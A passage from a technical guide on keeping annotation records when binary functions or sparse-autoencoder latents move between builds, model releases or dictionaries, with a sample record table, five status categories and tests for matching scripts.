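If the model has changed as well, the directions of the old latents have to change too, as they did when Kissane and colleagues continued training a base model's dictionary on the chat model. By the calculation above, a high cosine similarity between a latent's old and new directions is then partly a result of starting the training from the old one. Comparing the latent's old and new activations on the same tokens gives better evidence that it still does the same thing.

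### A record for each annotation

Each note needs a permanent number separate from the address or latent index, as in Intermediary. The record lists each address or latent index the note has been attached to and the evidence for attaching it there. The table shows records for `report_fault` from the radio program and for latent A2, "contract clauses", whose match was unclear. The new values are invented.

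| Field | Function | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent number | F-0005 | L-0212 |
| Note | `report_fault`, records a checksum error | contract clauses |
| Old location | build 1 (file hash 7C1E…), 0x4012A0 | model release 1, layer 15, dictionary A, latent 2 |
| Evidence to search for | byte hash C4, WARP GUID, string "bad checksum" | decoder direction, encoder row, threshold, 50 excerpts with activations |
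| New location | build 2 (file hash 90B4…), 0x401310 | same model and layer, dictionary B, latent 2 or 3 |
| Method and score | string references, one candidate in each build | decoder cosine, 0.72 for B2 and 0.74 for B3 |
| Tests | analyst read both versions, note still true | label score 0.90 on A2, 0.68 on B2, 0.71 on B3; layer error 0.55 and 0.52 |
| Status | carried | doubtful |

The file hash identifies the build more reliably than a version number, which a vendor can reuse. For a WARP GUID, the record should also include the load address because, according to Binary Ninja, a wrong address can make the tool zero out ordinary constants.

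The latent's record holds its weights because the old dictionary may not be available later. For activations of 2,304 numbers at four bytes each, a direction takes about 9 kilobytes, and all the directions of a dictionary with 16,384 latents take about 151 megabytes. Storing the encoder rows as well doubles that. The record should also state how the team scaled the directions. The excerpts should include some that activate the latent weakly and a few near misses that don't activate it. The record should store their text so that anyone can run a new dictionary on it.

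Storing test results as numbers is better than storing them as "passed". A team with a stricter limit can compare a recorded output error of 0.18 with that limit, but would have to rerun the test if the record contained only the fact that the latent had passed at a limit of 0.25.

Five statuses cover most cases:

- **Carried.** The item has one counterpart, and someone or some test has confirmed that the note fits it.
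- **Split.** The item has several counterparts. The record lists each one with its share, such as the 64% and 36% for "base64", and each needs a narrower label.
- **Merged.** Several old items now share one counterpart. Intermediary had to drop a number here, but a private record can keep both and point them to the same place.
- **Lost.** A search found no counterpart. The record should give the reason if anyone knows it, for example that the developers deleted the function, or that a second dictionary trained on the old model lacks the latent too.
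- **Doubtful.** There is a candidate, but nobody has settled whether it is the right one.

Records of annotations that could not be carried over should be kept, because a latent missing from one training run may reappear in the next. Each new transfer should search again for all of these annotations, using both the original and the most recent evidence.

The matching script also needs testing, which can be done on altered copies of the dictionary where the correct matches are known. In one copy, Li reordered the latents and rescaled their directions, and changed the encoder to match so that every contribution stayed the same. A correct script has to recover the order, and every pair has to pass the output test. In another copy, he moved the encoder rows to different latents and left the directions unchanged. Every decoder cosine was still exactly 1, but no pair passed the output test. A script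 that carries labels from the original dictionary to this second copy is comparing only directions.
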